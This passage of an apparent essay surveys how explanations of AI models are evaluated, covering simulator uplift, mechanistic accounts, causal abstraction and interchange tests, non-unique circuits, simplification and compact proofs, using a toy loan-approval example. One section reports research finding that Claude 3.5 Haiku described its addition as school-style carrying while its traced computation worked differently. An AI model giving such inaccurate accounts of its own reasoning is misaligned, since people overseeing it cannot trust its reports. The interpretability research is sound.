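| No explanation | 2 | 2 |
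| "High income" | 3 | 5 |
| "High income and low debt" | 2 | 5 |
| The lender's full rule | 3 | 6 |

When the test changes one fact at a time, "high income" has a normalized gain of 1, the same as the full rule, although the lender refuses some people with a high income. "High income and low debt" has a gain of 0, although it is a minimal sufficient reason for approval. When the test includes changes to two facts, both partial explanations have a gain of 0.75, and the full rule still has a gain of 1.

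Mayne and colleagues criticize changing only one feature at a time for this reason, and their own pairs can differ in two features. Changing two features would reveal the roles of debt and postcode in the lender's decision, but it would miss three interchangeable causes. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With 20 yes/no facts, there are 20 ways to change one, 190 ways to change two and 1,140 ways to change three, and a prompt contains far more than 20 things that someone could change.

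Karvonen and colleagues had a good reason to remove edits that changed more than one thing, since a careless edit to a long prompt can have several effects, and nobody can tell which of them mattered. But the same filter would probably remove the one edit that reveals the role of debt and postcode in the lender's decision, because it changes both. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by making each change separately as well as together.

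A quicker version of the test for a sufficient reason is to change everything the explanation leaves out at once. If the stated reason is "high income", the evaluator changes both the debt and the postcode, and the decision becomes a refusal, so the explanation is missing something. If the reason is "high income and low debt", the evaluator changes only the postcode, and the approval stands. This check can miss a cause if two of the changes cancel each other out.

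Edits can also change the original case too much. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model that says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the simulator has to know what the model believes about dollar bills. A wrong prediction may then result from the simulator's lack of that knowledge rather than from a flaw in the explanation.

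### Simulators that already know the answer

Uplift depends on the simulator as well as on the explanation. If a simulator can already apply the lender's rule, it predicts every decision correctly without the explanation. Even a perfect explanation then has zero uplift, and the normalized gain is undefined (zero divided by zero). A vague remark about income might greatly improve the predictions of a simulator that has no information about lending.

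In their study of yes/no questions, Hong and Roth measured an average uplift of about 0.30 with a weaker language model as the simulator and about 0.15 with a stronger one. Both simulators received the same explanations, but the stronger one predicted better without them. The uplift also depended on the kind of edit. When the researchers added background facts to a question, the stronger simulator was right 63% of the time without an explanation, compared with 41% for the weaker one, so its predictions had less room to improve. The simulators could also decline to guess, so part of the uplift may come from guessing more often rather than more accurately.

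Hong and Roth also warn of anchoring, in which the simulator repeats the model's original answer. When most edits leave the answer unchanged, this strategy scores well, so the baseline score looks like evidence that the simulator understands the model. Mayne and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing records with a mix of correct answers, and Karvonen and colleagues by using equal numbers of true and false claims.

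Dividing by the possible improvement makes simulators easier to compare, but it makes small gains look large when the baseline is nearly perfect. If accuracy without the explanation is 98%, one extra correct prediction in 100 produces a normalized gain of 50%. Evaluators therefore need to report the baseline with the gain and use more than one simulator. They can also look separately at the cases where the simulator was unsure beforehand. Karvonen and colleagues did this for Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, keeping the 65% of claims to which the predictor had given a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The predictor had more room to improve on these claims, but the activation-reading tools still did not improve its predictions.

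## Causal mechanism: describing the process inside the model

The example lender's full rule predicts every decision correctly, whatever anyone changes in an application. But it doesn't show how the lender gets from the application to the decision, because two models can follow the same rule and compute it differently. On the mechanistic account, an explanation has to describe at least some of what happens between input and output, and a rule that only connects the two restates what needs explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives the example of explaining a powder's effects by its "hallucinogenic virtue", which only means that it makes people hallucinate.

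### Processes, parts and activities

Wesley Salmon, who raised the example of the birth control pills against Hempel, proposed in 1984 that explaining an event means showing how it fits into the world's network of causal processes and interactions. A causal process can carry a mark. If someone scratches a rolling ball, the ball keeps the scratch as it rolls on. A moving shadow can't carry a mark, because a bump in the wall distorts the shadow only while it passes over the bump. An interaction occurs when two processes meet and change each other, as when two particles collide. No causal process runs from a shadow back to the flagpole, so the shadow's length can't explain the pole's height.

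Phil Dowe later replaced marks with conserved quantities such as energy and momentum. His version has trouble explaining how absences can be causes. The lender refuses some applicants because they lack a high income, but that lack doesn't transmit energy.

Salmon also distinguished between explaining where an event came from (etiological explanation) and explaining what it consists of (constitutive explanation). When a balloon expands, the etiological explanation might be that someone heated it, and the constitutive explanation is that the gas molecules inside it moved faster and hit the walls harder. "Her income is high and her debt is low" is an etiological explanation of an approval. A constitutive explanation would describe the calculation that turned those facts into a decision. Salmon never worked out the constitutive kind, and philosophers now called the new mechanists took up the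 task.

In 2000, the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published an influential definition of a mechanism. They said it consists of entities and activities, organized so that they regularly bring about a change from starting conditions to end conditions. In the greenhouse effect, the entities include the sun, the earth and the gases in the atmosphere. The activities include the sun radiating visible light, the warmed earth radiating infrared, and the gases absorbing it. The organization matters too, since the gases trap heat only because they surround the earth.

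The new mechanists also distinguish a "how-possibly" model, which describes parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon, from a "how-actually" model, which describes the ones that do produce it. Someone who sees only an AI model's answers can't tell which kind of description they have.

Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse, which gave a role to channels opening and closing in the cell membrane but didn't specify which molecules made them do so. Craver called it a "mechanism sketch" for that reason. Critics replied that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, and Craver has since stressed that an explanation needs some detail about the mechanism but not all of it. This weaker requirement suits AI models, because a fully detailed explanation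 would have to include every multiplication in the network.

### Telling working parts from bystanders

A large network computes very many internal values for each input, and many have little to do with any particular decision. In 2007 Craver proposed a test, known as mutual manipulability, for picking out a mechanism's working parts. Something is a working part if it lies inside the system, if changing it changes the system's behaviour, and if changing that behaviour changes it.

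Suppose a lending model keeps an internal copy of each decision for a log. The copy changes whenever the decision does, but it fails the test because overwriting it has no effect on the decision. Cutting the computer's power supply does stop the decision, but the supply also fails the test because it runs the same way for every applicant. An internal value for "debt is low" could pass, since changing it could change the decision and it could also change when the decision does.

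*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* explains Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini's objection that the test is impossible to carry out, because a proper intervention changes one thing independently of the other, and nobody can change a whole independently of its parts. Craver, Glennan and Povich reply in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* that their critics confuse what makes a part relevant with how scientists find evidence of its relevance. On their revised view, a working part is one that lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output, and experiments in both directions are evidence that it does. This view is easy to apply to a neural network, where each layer's values are computed from earlier ones and feed into later ones.

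Interpretability researchers already work much this way. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* describes how Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied neurons that respond to curves in an image classifier called InceptionV1. They sorted the neurons in its first five convolutional layers into families and traced the connections between them. They found that simple edge filters feed into line detectors, which feed into curve detectors. They then built the same algorithm from scratch in a new network. Rebuilding is a strong check on a how-possibly model, since a mechanism with a missing part usually won't run, but it can't show that the original network works the same way.

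### Matching the intermediate steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn the demand for a how-actually model into a definition. An explanation *E* is explanatorily faithful to a model *M*, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that

*sᵢ* ≈ *xᵢ* at every layer *i*

where *sᵢ* is the intermediate state that *E* implies and *xᵢ* is the state that *M* computes. It isn't enough for the outputs to agree if the algorithms behind them differ. This is an exact version of mechanistic faithfulness. It requires an explanation specific enough to run like a computer program, with each stage located somewhere in the network. It also presupposes that people could understand the algorithm if they had it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability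 is a hopeless project without it.

The definition leaves open how to translate between an explanation's intermediate states and the network's. The explanation's state might be "debt is low", while the network's is a list of several thousand numbers. A match between the two also doesn't show that the network uses the matched value. A lending model could compute "debt is low or postcode is northern" without using the result anywhere else in the network. An explanation that relied on that value would match the network's state and still be wrong about how the model produces its decisions.

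### The interchange test

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple algorithm accurately describes a complicated system, and it deals with both matters. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, start with an algorithm whose intermediate values have names. They assign each named value to a group of neurons, leave the remaining neurons unassigned, and specify which activations stand for which value. They then test the claim as follows:

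1. Run the network on one input, called the base.
2. Run it on another input, called the source, and record the activations assigned to one of the named values.
3. Run the base again, replacing those activations with the recorded ones.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these replacements after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, the replacements change nothing and the score is ordinary accuracy.

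Two networks for the example lender show what the test adds. The joint network first computes whether the applicant has low debt or a northern postcode, and approves if that value is "yes" and income is high. The split network computes "high income and low debt" and "high income and northern postcode" separately, and approves if either is "yes". Both networks make the same decision for all eight kinds of applicant. In the test below, the base applicant has a high income but neither low debt nor a northern postcode, and the source applicant has only low debt.

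| | Joint network | Split network |
|---|---|---|
| Internal values for the base | no | no, no |
| Decision for the base | refuse | refuse |
| Internal values for the source | yes | no, no |
| Decision for the base after copying | approve | refuse |

The explanation "it first checks whether debt is low or the postcode is northern" implies an approval after copying. This explanation is correct for the joint network but wrong for the split one.

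With eight kinds of applicant, there are 64 pairs of base and source. The explanation predicts the joint network's output in all 64. For the split network, it is right in only 40 if the tester copies both internal values, and in 44 if the tester copies just one. When the tester copies both, the 24 failures are the pairs in which the source has low debt or a northern postcode and the two applicants differ in income. No other reading of the split network's two values would make the explanation correct. Both values are "no" for an applicant with only low debt and also for one with no advantages, so they lack the information the explanation needs.

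The difference matters when someone needs to change the network. Suppose a regulator orders the lender to stop using postcodes. In the split network, an engineer can switch off the value for "high income and northern postcode", and applicants with high income and low debt still get their loans. In the joint network, switching off the one internal value would make the network refuse everyone. Someone who knows only the rule can't tell whether this repair will work.

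Causal abstraction also gives a precise answer to the dispute about detail: an explanation can leave out any amount of detail as long as the simplified algorithm still predicts the effects of the replacements. Geiger and colleagues prove that every translation of this kind combines three simplifications: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. They illustrate merged values with a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too.

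In trained networks, a value may be spread across many neurons that also have other functions. Researchers then use distributed alignment search, which looks for a way to rotate the network's activations into new coordinates so that swapping a few of those coordinates has the predicted effect. The match is rarely perfect in large language models, where *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the aim as approximate abstraction, with the interchange score measuring how close the approximation is.

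### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two paths running in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. The model's own explanation described only the method taught in school, carrying the one.

By the covering-law account, the verdict depends on how one reads this. As a rule for sums, carrying is correct and entails 95. As a report of what the model did, it contains a false premise, and Hempel required every premise to be true. The unificationist account favours the self-explanation, because one short pattern covers sums of any length, whereas the traced paths involve lookup tables. On the interventionist account, it does well for changes to the question, because carrying gives the model's new answer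 whenever the model adds correctly. (Its uplift would be close to zero, since a simulator that can add doesn't need the explanation.)

Only the mechanistic account clearly rules out the model's self-explanation. That explanation implies that the model uses a carried digit, which is 1 for 36 + 59 and 0 for 31 + 52. Copying the 0 into the run for 36 + 59 should then change the answer from 95 to 85, but the traced paths contain no carried digit to copy.

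The two accounts also predict different mistakes. A person who uses the school method can forget to carry, but not in 31 + 52, where there is nothing to carry. A model that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit could still get 73 or 93 if its estimate were far enough off. Knowing the mechanism therefore helps predict when the model's arithmetic will fail, even though the carrying account predicts its correct answers just as well.

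Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from human-written explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding during training. If so, we should expect a model's explanation not to match its process wherever people's standard account of a task differs from what the network learned to do.

### Whether a network contains causes

Some philosophers object that the mechanistic account can't apply to neural networks. According to Páez, the nodes of a network pass each other numbers, not physical quantities, so causal talk about networks is "purely analogical". Machamer, Darden and Craver identify a mechanism's parts by their physical properties and their locations in space and time, which numbers don't have. Páez thinks the physical causes in the computer running the network don't help, because nobody could match them to the mathematical operations. He also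 cites Juan Durán's point that each run of a program uses different physical elements of the machine.

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, agrees that a model is an abstract object without causes in the strict sense. A model's output follows from its weights and input by calculation, so it could not have been different, just as 2 + 2 could not have been 5. But Buijsman thinks interventions still make sense. We can ask what the output would be if the input or an artificial neuron had a different value, and find out by running the model on a computer. If the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly, the answer also holds for the abstract model.

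Rabiza replies to the objection more directly, by treating artificial neurons as abstract descriptions of components that ultimately belong to the hardware. This seems right for a model in use. An interchange test overwrites numbers in a computer's memory, and the computer then produces a different answer. Both the change and its effect are physical, even if it is easiest to describe them mathematically. It is also not a problem that different runs use different circuits, since biologists describe one mechanism for making a protein even though different cells use different molecules to make it.

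The objection counts against Salmon's version of the theory, because "debt is low" is neither a mark nor a quantity of energy. It hardly weakens the interchange test, which Buijsman's position would allow under another name.

### When several mechanisms pass

More seriously, incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations of which logical operations its neurons might be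 performing.

Removing the rest of the network is a weak test. Suppose a third lender's network contains both the joint and the split calculation and approves an applicant if either one outputs "yes". Each calculation gives all eight correct decisions with the other removed, so each counts as a perfect circuit. The interchange test is stricter because it leaves the rest of the network in place. For an applicant with high income and low debt, we replace the joint calculation's output with the "no" it gives for someone with neither low debt nor a northern postcode. If the decision depended only on the joint calculation, it would become a refusal. But the split calculation still outputs "yes", so the network approves.

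Even the interchange test didn't single out one explanation for the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 arrangements. As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the number of perfect matches under the interchange test rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation.

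These totals overstate the problem for most readers of an explanation. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations, but an applicant doesn't care which neurons check her debt. Disagreements about the algorithm matter more. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle them, since several can be about equally simple. The researchers also doubt that having one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest stricter tests, including a requirement to justify whatever an explanation leaves out. They also consider giving up on uniqueness and asking only that an explanation support prediction and control. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

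The experiments used tiny networks, and nobody can list all the circuits in a language model. But the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale needs to show why.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise another objection to the interchange test in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The test needs a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's values, and in principle this translation can be arbitrarily complex. They prove that without limits on the translation, and under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task passes the test on any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that each layer retains all the information about the input and that suitable activations in each layer can produce any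 output. A flexible enough translation can then read the whole input from a layer, calculate the algorithm's intermediate values, and write back activations that lead to the required answer, so a pass would reflect the translation's calculations rather than the network's.

This proof does not apply to the split network, but only because that network discards information. If its activations also held faint traces of the three original facts, and small changes to those traces could change the decision, an unlimited translation could make it look like the joint network.

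The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm determines the order of the names, then picks one. They tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a complex translation, the algorithm scored 100% on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. It also matched the two smallest trained models, though less closely, and neither could do the task. These scores came from examples kept out of the translation's training data, so simple memorization of those examples can't explain them.

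Linear translations, such as the rotations in distributed alignment search, worked much better. For the largest Pythia model, their score rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, and came close to 100% only at the end. Allowing only linear translations is therefore the obvious remedy, but such a test would miss information stored in non-linear ways, and networks seem to store some information like that. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a translation may be.

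Even without settling that question, an evaluator can run the same test, with the same kind of translation, on a network with random weights. If the explanation passes there too, its success on the trained model is no evidence about what training produced. This control would have revealed the problem with the 100% scores, though it wouldn't identify a unique mechanism.

### How much of a model these methods reach

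Mechanistic explanations cover only part of what language models do. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

Like the activation-reading tools that failed to improve predictions, much other research identifies what a model represents without showing how the model uses that information. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly states that analysing features describes activations in isolation, and that only circuits show how components interact across layers. In the new mechanists' terms, a list of features gives the parts of a mechanism but not their organization.

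Aaron Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025 to compare methods for finding circuits, the components and connections behind a behaviour, and methods for locating a particular intermediate value. Distributed alignment search did best at locating values, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. Because nobody knows the true circuit in most language models, the circuit contest mainly measures how well a proposed circuit preserves the model's behaviour. Results from Méloux and colleagues suggest that several incompatible circuits could score well on such a measure.

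Researchers also disagree about what the parts are. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) argues that features and circuits are simplified substitutes for the model, built from researchers' own concepts, which they can mistake for the model's. The interchange test partly guards against this mistake, since a value labelled "debt is low" has to affect the decision as low debt would. But the test can't rule out that the value stands for something broader, such as "has good credit", if the two coincide in every case tested.

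Researchers also disagree about whether individual neurons are the right parts to study. Geiger and colleagues consider them insufficient units of analysis because one neuron can help represent several unrelated concepts. But some neurons, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1, do seem to have a recognizable function. Sutter and colleagues also mention Andrej Karpathy's 2015 demonstration that a single neuron in a language model could carry meaningful information.

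If most neurons had a single clear role, researchers could match an explanation's values directly to neurons, which would remove most of the freedom that Sutter and colleagues exploited. But even a neuron with one role may share it with many others. In Sutter's experiments on a small network, matching values to sets of neurons without rotation generally gave the lowest interchange scores, even though the network performed its task almost perfectly.

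## When a more general explanation is a less faithful one

A complete account of what every neuron in a large network does would be too long for most people to use, so practical explanations have to simplify. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that such explanations "must be wrong". If so, anyone who grades explanations has to choose between short, general ones and true ones.

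### Does a simpler explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin's argument concerns black boxes, which are models that are too complicated for people to understand or that their owners keep secret. In outline, it runs:

1. An explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model whose purpose is to reproduce the first one's outputs.
2. If it reproduced the original perfectly, people could use it and discard the original.
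3. The original would then be interpretable, so it wouldn't be a black box.
4. Therefore, any explanation of a black box is wrong for some inputs.

Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. People who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust the explanation or the model.

The premise that an explanation stands in for the whole model fails when the explanation only leaves things out. The example lender approves anyone with a high income and either low debt or a northern postcode. "Everyone with a high income and low debt gets a loan" is shorter than that rule and has no exceptions. But it covers only two of the eight kinds of applicant, so it can't replace the lender unless we add "and nobody else does". That addition makes the explanation general enough to cover all eight kinds, but also makes it wrong about applicants with a high income,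 high debt and a northern postcode.

Rudin's conclusion is also partly a matter of definition, because Rudin counts any model with a perfect explanation as interpretable. A network with millions of weights could follow the lender's rule exactly, and one line would then describe all its decisions. On Rudin's terms, the network would stop being a black box once someone found that line. Rudin would probably advise the lender to use the rule and drop the network, which is often good advice. For example, Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use. But the advice doesn't help with chatbots, because nobody has a simple set of rules that could replace one.

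Simplifying can therefore mean several things:

- Leaving out means that everything in the explanation is true but some questions go unanswered, as with "everyone with a high income and low debt gets a loan".
- Approximating means making a claim that is wrong in some cases but close to the truth. "The lender approves people with a high income and low debt, and nobody else" is right for seven of the eight kinds of applicant.
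- Falsifying means misdescribing what the decision depends on or how the model reaches it, as with "the lender ignores postcodes".

A reader who mistakes the approximation for the whole rule will infer the falsehood. Rudin gives the real example of ProPublica, a news organization that fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a rule that uses race can reproduce many of the predictions of a system that never uses it.

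Leaving things out can also make a true explanation useless. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that a classifier responds to. Rudin shows two maps of one dog photograph that look almost the same, though one explains the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute".

### When the hidden case is common

The accuracy of "high income and low debt, and nobody else" depends on who applies.

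| Share of applicants with high income, high debt and a northern postcode | Accuracy of the short rule |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 8 | 87.5% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% |

The postcode decides the outcome only for applicants with high income and high debt. Those are the applicants the regulator needs to know about, yet an explanation that omits the postcode's role could score 99.9%. An evaluator can catch this by reporting accuracy separately for the people an omitted fact might affect. Among applicants with high income and high debt, the short rule is right only about those outside the north.

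*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Suppose an explanation's error rate is at most ε₀ higher than the true model's overall, but at least δ higher in some group. If members of that group replace a share λ of the population, the explanation's error rate will be at least λδ − ε₀ higher than the true model's. For the lender, let the hidden group be 1 in 1,000 applicants, so that ε₀ is 0.001 and δ is 1. Replacing a tenth of the applicants with members of that group raises the short rule's error rate from 0.1% to about 10%, although the lender hasn't changed.

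Li concludes that no single explanation that simplifies a model can stay valid in every population. This holds for approximations, but the theorem assumes that the explanation is wrong about some group. It therefore doesn't cover a rule such as "everyone with a high income and low debt gets a loan", which stays true whoever applies.

### Removing what makes no difference

In *Depth* (2008), the philosopher Michael Strevens describes a way to simplify an explanation without making it false. He starts with a detailed description of the causes that together entail an event. He then removes every premise that isn't needed to entail the event, and weakens the others as far as he can while they still entail it. If a rock broke a window and we want to explain only that the window broke, most facts about the rock drop out because they affect only how it broke. The remaining facts made a difference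 to whether it broke. Strevens calls this the kairetic account.

Suppose a model approves an applicant who lives outside the north and has a high income and low debt. Strevens's account removes her name and postcode from the explanation and replaces her exact salary with "high income", which leaves a minimal sufficient reason. But Strevens also allows weaker premises, so "low debt" could become "low debt or a northern postcode", which still entails the approval and covers more people. The same step would turn "a rock hit the window" into "a rock or a sonic boom hit the window", which is a worse explanation.

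Strevens blocks such steps by requiring cohesion. The different situations that would make the explanation true must be close according to fundamental physics, which rocks and sonic booms are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether physics gives a principled basis for these judgements. Strevens counts wings made of different materials as close, but he seems committed to saying that two similar rocks thrown a moment apart are not.

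The account therefore doesn't yet provide a procedure. Strevens wants the best combination of generality, cohesion and accuracy. The review of *Depth* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that he doesn't specify how to measure them or how much of one is worth giving up for another. Kitcher similarly didn't assign weights to his measures of unification.

For neural networks, an evaluator could fill part of this gap by using the network's own structure in place of physics. In the lender's joint network, low debt and a northern postcode lead to approval by the same route, so "low debt or a northern postcode" is a cohesive premise. In the split network, they lead to approval by separate routes, so each approval should get its own explanation. Strevens didn't propose this adaptation. It relies on the interchange test to tell the two networks apart, so it inherits that test's weaknesses,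 but it gives a definite answer about when a more general premise is legitimate.

### Falsehoods that help

Besides leaving things out, scientists often include statements they know to be false, a practice called idealization. For example, simple gas models assume that molecules never collide. Strevens defends such falsehoods when they concern things that make no difference to what is being explained. According to *The Montreal Review*'s summary of *Depth*, collisions make no difference to whether a gas obeys Boyle's law, which relates pressure to volume.

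By this standard, whether a falsehood is harmless depends on what someone is explaining. The false claim that the lender ignores postcodes is harmless in an explanation of why an applicant with a high income and low debt was approved. But it makes an explanation of why one with a high income and high debt was refused wrong, since a northern postcode would have got her the loan.

Other philosophers defend idealization more broadly. Catherine Elgin argues that a false statement can be "true enough" if its distance from the truth doesn't matter for the purpose at hand. Angela Potochnik argues that scientists also idealize away causes that do make a difference, to reveal a pattern they care about. One of her examples is the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how predator and prey numbers rise and fall. The equations apply to animals as different as lions and spiders, so on Strevens's account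 they don't explain very deeply by themselves. Strevens replies that they can still explain if they presuppose a suitable mechanism for each species. Potochnik notes that the biologists who use the equations don't seem troubled by the lack of cohesion.

Critics say that explaining a black-box AI model with a separate, simpler model only rationalizes the black box's decisions, because the simpler model works differently. Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that such explanations are idealized scientific models, which misrepresent their subject but can still give people a real understanding of it.

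This defence answers the claim that a false explanation can never help, but it works best for explanations that state their limits. Scientists usually know which of their assumptions are false and roughly when that matters, while a loan applicant who hears "it was your income and debt" doesn't. For the lender, a short and true explanation could be "income and debt settle the decision, except for people with a high income and high debt", which also shows the regulator which applicants to look at.

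### Proofs that put a number on the trade-off

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) gives a way to measure what an explanation loses by being short. It turns a mechanistic explanation into a proof that the model is right at least a certain share of the time. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the proof has to use the worst case. For example, "everyone with a high income and low debt gets a loan" proves only that the lender approves at least two of the eight kinds of applicant, when the true number is three. The full rule proves that it is three, and so does checking all eight kinds, which needs no explanation but takes longer.

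They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind chatbots) to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models do this by giving more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times more for each increase of one, and copying the number that gets the most attention. The table compares four of the 102 proof strategies, with results averaged over all the models.

| What the proof does | Operations needed | Free parameters left unexplained | Accuracy proved |
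|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every input | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| Splits the model into three paths and checks only certain simple inputs | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Also treats all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Also approximates the attention calculation cheaply | 2 million | 4,000 | 31.6% |

Shortening the proof loosens the bound by widely varying amounts. Splitting the model into its paths makes the proof about four million times shorter and loosens the bound by less than five percentage points. The next simplification makes the proof only about 16 times shorter but loosens the bound by 25 points. For proofs of similar length, the bound was usually tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

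But a loose bound doesn't always mean a bad explanation. Without one algebraic trick for adding two quantities, the bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9% for a proof of about the same length. A bound can also be loose because small errors accumulate. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix in the attention calculation separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

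*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to compare rival explanations. The networks it studies had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had published different accounts of how they do this, and the paper proposes a third. To test an explanation, a program builds an idealized network that follows it exactly, then calculates how far the real network's outputs could be from the idealized ones. If the idealized network scores the right answer above all others by more than that distance, the real network must also get it right. The idealized network deliberately misrepresents the real one, but its error is measured, as Fleisher's defence requires.

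On 100 networks, running every input took 2.20 seconds and proved 100% accuracy on average. The proof based on Wu's explanation took 0.75 seconds and gave an average bound of 50.4%. It worked almost perfectly for about half the networks and gave a bound of zero for the rest. Many of the networks with a zero bound don't fit the explanation, and without them the average rises to 91.7%. One of the earlier explanations gave a bound of zero for every network, although it includes correct observations about individual neurons. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation and a loose one as only weak evidence against it.

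So far the method works only on small models or parts of models. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, used it on a network that adds numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours. They showed that one layer approximates an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles, one per neuron, and they could bound the layer's error without running it on every input. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes an attempt to generate proofs automatically for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, using a dictionary of features that spans several layers. The bounds were informative for single layers but not for the whole model.

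Other researchers prove how closely an explanation matches a model, but not that the model is accurate. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) find circuits that provably agree with a model throughout a continuous region of inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study the simpler networks, such as sparse autoencoders, whose features researchers interpret in place of the model's neurons. In GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym changed most of an autoencoder's 20 strongest features. Some of that change may faithfully reflect the model, since GPT-2's next-word prediction also changed for 21% of the synonyms.

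Ladner and Althoff also calculated a guaranteed limit on how far the autoencoder's output could differ from the activations it is meant to reproduce, across all inputs in a region around a sentence. They then retrained one autoencoder to lower that limit, which cut it by about 90% and reduced the number of features used at a time by 81%, to about 14 on average. The autoencoder became both simpler and more faithful, so an explanation that is complicated and inaccurate may just be a poor one. Still, they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 strongest features under a change of wording.

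### When different methods agree

Most explanations don't come with a proof, so evaluators may look for agreement instead. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) proposes two requirements. First, each method must be robust by itself, giving similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. Second, different methods with the same goal must agree about the same case, within some tolerance, and must not agree about cases that differ.

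Popular explanation methods often fail. Schuster and Boge cite studies in which SHAP and LIME, two common attribution methods, rarely agreed. In another study, most saliency maps looked much the same for a trained network as for one with random weights. Requiring different explanations for different cases would expose this failure, as it would for the husky and flute maps.

Agreement is nevertheless a doubtful requirement, because two correct explanations can differ. The applicant with all three advantages has two minimal sufficient reasons for approval, so two methods could report different reasons, both correct, and fail the test.

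Methods can also agree on a false result, as Schuster and Boge acknowledge. Ten methods that each change one fact at a time would all wrongly indicate that neither debt nor postcode matters for that applicant.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they make their mistakes independently. Suppose a method gives the result "postcode doesn't matter" 90% of the time when that is true and 30% of the time when it is false. This result triples the odds that the postcode doesn't matter, so a probability of 50% rises to 75%. The same result from a second method with the same error rates triples the odds again, raising the probability to 90%, if the two methods' errors are independent. If the two methods always give the same result, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 75%.

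Schuster and Boge write that consistency is in general the only available way to make explanations more trustworthy, because nobody knows the true explanation. They overlook direct tests that work without knowing it, such as the prompt edits by Karvonen and colleagues. They also note that nobody has yet measured how strongly their kind of robustness correlates with correctness.

### Rival explanations that fit equally well

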